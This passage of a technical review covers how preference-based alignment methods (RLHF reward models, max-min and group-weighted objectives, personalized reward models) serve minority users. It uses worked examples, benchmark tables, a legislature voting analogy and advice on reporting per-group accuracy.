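Both methods assume that the developer knows the groups or can find them. Chakraborty and colleagues sorted all their users correctly after four rounds, but they had only 60 simulated users in two equal groups. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) tested three groups of 20 simulated raters, who wanted concise, detailed or technical answers. Its clustering matched the true groups only partly, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Separate reward models for these clusters still raised the worst group's accuracy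 from 40% to 64%. The groups were equal in size, so a shared reward can fail some users even when nobody is in a minority.

Real users may not form groups at all. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) objects that group-based methods usually rely on stable, coherent groups, whereas people's preferences may be more fluid. A max-min policy can protect only the groups it is given. If someone shares one unusual preference with one group and a different one with another, there may be no group whose reward fits them. Similarly, a survey model with three types of people placed many respondents with mixed views at the midpoint.

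### Is the worst-off group the right target?

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, seek a compromise between averaging groups' rewards, which neglects the worst-off group, and optimizing for that group alone (max-min), which lowers overall alignment. Their system keeps a running score for each group and gives more weight to groups with low scores. If two groups score 0.8 and 0.6, the second gets about seven times the weight of the first. On survey questions, this weighting raised the worst group's score by up to 28% over averaging, and in most tests the overall score was higher than under max-min. The targets were another model's predictions of how each group would answer, so any errors in them would carry over into the results.

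Others defend averaging. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) argues that widely accepted axioms justify adding up users' utilities, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) also aims to maximize users' average reward when one policy serves everyone. But neither position supports the standard reward model, because the average reward can't be inferred from pooled choices. Suppose 90% of users prefer A by 0.5 points and 10% prefer B by 6. B's average reward is 0.15 points higher, but 56% of the choices are for A, so a shared reward model favors A. Users can choose B at most 100% of the time, however strongly they prefer it, which limits how much a strong preference can count. To serve the minority in this example, a utilitarian would need to know who made each choice.

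In the Bradley-Terry model, adding 10 points to all of a group's rewards changes no predicted choice, but it can change which group has the lowest reward, and so which response max-min picks. To use max-min, the developer therefore has to decide when two groups count as equally well off. Adding up rewards avoids this problem, since a constant doesn't affect which response has the highest total, but it still treats people who answer more consistently as if they cared more.

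### Giving different groups different responses

Much of this conflict disappears if the system can treat users differently. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) note in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that chatbots with user accounts often have information about who is asking. In their method, the developer names the groups in advance, and a user can belong to several. The method learns response probabilities for each group from one comparison per user, then mixes the probabilities for all of a user's groups.

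They measure the result by distortion, which is the welfare a group could get from its best fixed set of response probabilities, divided by the welfare it actually gets. With enough data, their method guarantees every named group a distortion of at most

(β/2) × (e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1)

where β measures how reliably people choose what they like more. The limit is 1.08 when β is 1 and 2.07 when β is 4. It gets worse as choices become more reliable because perfectly consistent choices show which response a person prefers but not by how much. Small groups again need more data. For the same precision, a group one tenth as large requires ten times as many users overall.

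Brodkey and colleagues tested the group-based method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using six overlapping groups defined by traits such as age, gender and coffee expertise. Distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08 with this method, 1.28 with a shared policy trained on the same people, and 1.12 with a coffee picked at random. The shared policy raised average welfare above the random level by making several groups worse off. The group-based method had the lowest distortion in all six groups, one of which was the whole population, so helping the worst-served group did not make the others worse off.

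The researchers chose these groups partly because their preferences differed in a sample set aside for that purpose. Groups that reveal little about people's tastes would gain less. The guarantee also applies to averages within a group, so it doesn't cover someone who is unusual for their age and gender.

A reward model with a vector for each user doesn't need named groups, but it can still fit rare preferences poorly because common ones dominate the training of the part that all users share. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on two benchmarks, PersonalLLM and DSP. Its own method, also called PAFO, trains a specialist reward model for each group, then trains a single model to imitate the right specialist for each user. It needs group labels only during training.

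| Method | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| VPL (personalized) | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| P-RLHF (personalized) | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| More weight on minority data | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

VPL did no better for the minority than the shared model, while P-RLHF closed much of the gap. Giving the minority's data extra weight lowered the majority's score by about two points on DSP compared with P-RLHF, but did not lower it on PersonalLLM. PAFO improved on P-RLHF for both groups on both benchmarks.

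*P-GenRM* provides some evidence against a general bias toward large groups. It sorted the participants in PRISM into groups of very different sizes, and its accuracy was 65.2% when every group counted equally and 65.3% when every choice did. But the method found these groups itself, so this comparison would miss any group defined by a preference that the method failed to detect. And if PRISM participants' predictable preferences are mostly alike, as Eldagla and colleagues' results suggest, large groups may have had little to gain at the expense of small ones.

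### Two small factions that vote together

Minorities can also disappear when their members start from opposite ends of the space. Lee and colleagues simulated a legislature with two parties, each split into a faction of 70 and a faction of 10. On some bills, both small factions voted yes and both large ones voted no. They compared three ways of mapping the legislature in two dimensions.

Their own model places members and bills on the same map:

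log-odds of a "yes" = member's tendency to vote yes + bill's popularity − γ × distance between member and bill

Here γ sets how much distance matters. Suppose the first two terms add up to 2 and γ is 1.5. A member 0.5 units from the bill votes yes 78% of the time, and one 3 units away does so 8% of the time. Lee and colleagues call the model Euclidean because it uses straight-line distance.

The Euclidean model moved the two small factions closer together, placed the bills they shared nearby, and kept the two large factions apart. The Bayesian model of Clinton and colleagues instead stretched the legislature along a second axis, which hid the small coalition. A version of the Euclidean model that replaced distance with an inner product did the same.

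The stretched map may still represent the coalition, though. Two factions can be far apart on its first axis and still vote alike on bills that divide legislators along the second. Distances on the Bayesian model's map also have no fixed meaning. The result is therefore a reason for caution about finding factions by looking for clusters, as many analysts do.

The Euclidean map's advantage over the Bayesian model varies by simulation. With six factions of 30 members and half the bills dividing the parties, the map scored 0.62 on a measure of how cleanly the factions separate, where 1 is perfect, and the Bayesian model scored 0.16. In another simulation, with four factions, the map scored 0.86 and the Bayesian model scored 0.78.

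Lee and colleagues then applied the models to 1,225 votes by 451 members of the 118th House (2023–24). These members included about eight from the Squad and 22 from the Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-line conservative Republicans. The Bayesian model put the two groups at opposite ends of the left-right dimension and made little use of the second dimension, where positions had a standard deviation of 0.18, compared with 0.75 on the first. In the Euclidean model, positions on the second dimension had a standard deviation of 0.69, and this dimension separated both factions from their parties' mainstream. The model placed resolutions to withdraw troops from Syria and Somalia between the two factions, which had provided most of the votes for them. It placed the 2023 deal to raise the debt limit, which passed with votes from both parties, near the center.

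The Euclidean model gave the clearer picture but made worse predictions. Both models correctly classified about 94% of the votes used to fit them. When Lee and colleagues hid a fifth of the votes, the Euclidean model gave them a typical probability of 77%, compared with 85% for the Bayesian model. Its mean squared error was also higher, at 0.075 against 0.046. Lee and colleagues call their model competitive, but these figures suggest that it partly fitted noise. The factions are real, and the war powers votes explain their position, but an analyst should not treat every cluster on such a map as a group.

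Chatbot users could form similar coalitions. Suppose doctors and people with chronic illnesses both want exact drug doses, while most users prefer to be told to see a doctor. The doctors want technical language and the patients want plain language, so a developer who groups users by distance may put them in separate groups. Each group might then be too small for max-min to learn its reward, even though the two groups together have given enough answers about doses.

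### Three sources of error and their remedies

A user with unusual preferences can get poor predictions because the space was learned from too few similar people, because the user has given too few answers, or because the model infers the wrong preferences from those answers. The developer can often tell which by checking how the predictions change as the user answers more questions.

| Source of the error | Effect of more answers from the user | Remedy |
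|---|---|---|
| Too few similar people in training | little or none | Recruit more of them, or give their answers more weight when training the shared part |
| Too few answers from the user | the error shrinks | Ask more informative questions, or weaken the pull toward the average |
| Answers that the model misreads | the error stays or grows | Change the model or the form of the feedback |

When too few people like a given user take part in training, the space may lack a dimension that user needs, or the user may fall outside the region that the prototypes enclose. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) treats this as an identification problem and examines when users are diverse enough for their choices to reveal the directions that matter for a decision. Giving underrepresented users more weight helps only if the data include such people. A developer who has to recruit them has a limited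 budget, and according to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), spending it to maximize average utility can leave a subgroup's needs unmet even when the budget could cover everyone's. Giving priority groups more weight in the objective can correct this.

The second source is shrinkage, which can do harm even though it makes estimates more accurate on average. Suppose people's preferences have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each answer measures a person's preference with a random error whose standard deviation is 2. With four answers, the estimate that is most accurate on average gives half the weight to the person's answers and half to the population mean. With 16 answers, it gives 80% of the weight to the person's answers.

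| Person's distance from the average | Typical error, 4 answers, no shrinkage | Typical error, 4 answers, shrinkage | Typical error, 16 answers, no shrinkage | Typical error, 16 answers, shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.58 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

With four answers, shrinkage halves the average squared error. It helps everyone within 1.73 of the mean, about 92% of people, but makes estimates worse for the other 8%. Turning it off would double the average squared error, so a better remedy is to ask some people more questions. After four answers, the person at 3 has an expected estimate of 1.5, which only a few percent of users exceed. An estimate that high may mean the true preference is more extreme, so the system can use it as a cue to ask further questions.

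The developer could also shrink each estimate toward the average of the person's group. This moves the error to people who are unusual within their group. If the groups are based on age or gender, the system is also using demographics to infer what people want.

Answers that the model misreads are the most misleading, because it may become more confident as it gets them wrong. As with the Squad's protest votes, collecting more of the same feedback or giving it more weight would make the error worse.

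### What developers should report

An average can't show any of these errors, so developers should also report accuracy for each group they can identify, along with the group's size. But groups defined by age or country will miss people whose preferences are unrelated to either.

A developer can test whether accuracy falls with distance from the center without using group labels. The developer measures how often each person's choices differ from those of most users, then checks whether accuracy falls as this rate rises. This rate is safer to use than distances between user vectors, which change with the choice of axes. Zhao and colleagues similarly compared accuracy for each user with how common that user's preferences were. Users who answer at random will also differ from the majority often, but repeated questions can identify them.

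Measuring accuracy for the worst-served tenth of users would catch people whom both of the other breakdowns miss, but chance can make this figure too low. If a model is right 80% of the time for every user and the developer tests it on 20 choices from each, the tenth of users with the lowest scores would average about 63% by chance alone. To avoid this, the developer can use half of each person's test choices to identify the worst-served tenth and the other half to measure accuracy for that group.

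A single fairness score is a poor substitute for the scores of individual groups. Srewa and colleagues use an index that equals 1 when all groups have the same score. If nine groups score 0.8 and the tenth scores 0.4, the index is still 0.98, and if all ten score 0.4, it is 1. They also report the lowest group score, which is more informative because it would be 0.4 in both cases.

### Whether to serve a preference

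A developer could measure the minority's preference for B perfectly and still give everyone A. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the question of how a model should respond to disagreement from the question of whose judgments define success. A model could present both A and B as reasonable answers, adapt to each user, or give the two responses in proportion to their support. Developers can use preference data to check whether the model does what they intended, but the data can't settle which of these it should do.

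Training one reward model on pooled choices doesn't avoid the decision. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a model trained on the pooled labels of unrepresentative contractors follows an implicit aggregation rule, "not society's preferences".

The case for serving minority preferences is stronger for a chatbot than for a legislature. A law applies to everyone, so the minority has to live with what the majority chooses. A chatbot can give B to one user and still give A to others. In the opening example, this would give every user the response they usually prefer. Users' interests still conflict when they have to share something, such as a default response for people the system knows nothing about or a limited budget for collecting feedback.

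There are also good reasons to limit personalization. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu et al., 2025) compared eight personalization methods and found that personalization can increase safety misalignment by up to 20%. A user may want help with something that would harm other people, who have no say in the conversation. Some preferences also conflict with the user's interest in knowing the truth. In a second study with simulated ratings, Brodkey and colleagues included two false answers to the question of why the sky is blue. Few of the simulated users liked them best, but a system that only maximized ratings would give a false answer to any group that did.

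Privacy is another reason. To serve a minority, the system has to identify its members, and a user might not want a company to infer their religion or health from their choices. Letting users state the preferences they want the system to follow would reduce the need for such inferences.

None of these reasons depends on how rare a preference is. False answers, if harmful, are harmful even when most users like them, and a wish for longer explanations is harmless even if only one user in a thousand has it. A limit based on harm should therefore apply to popular preferences too. The developer should also tell users when a limit applies. Otherwise, someone who keeps getting A can't tell whether the system has estimated their preference wrongly or the limit is overriding a correct estimate, so they won't know whether more feedback could help.
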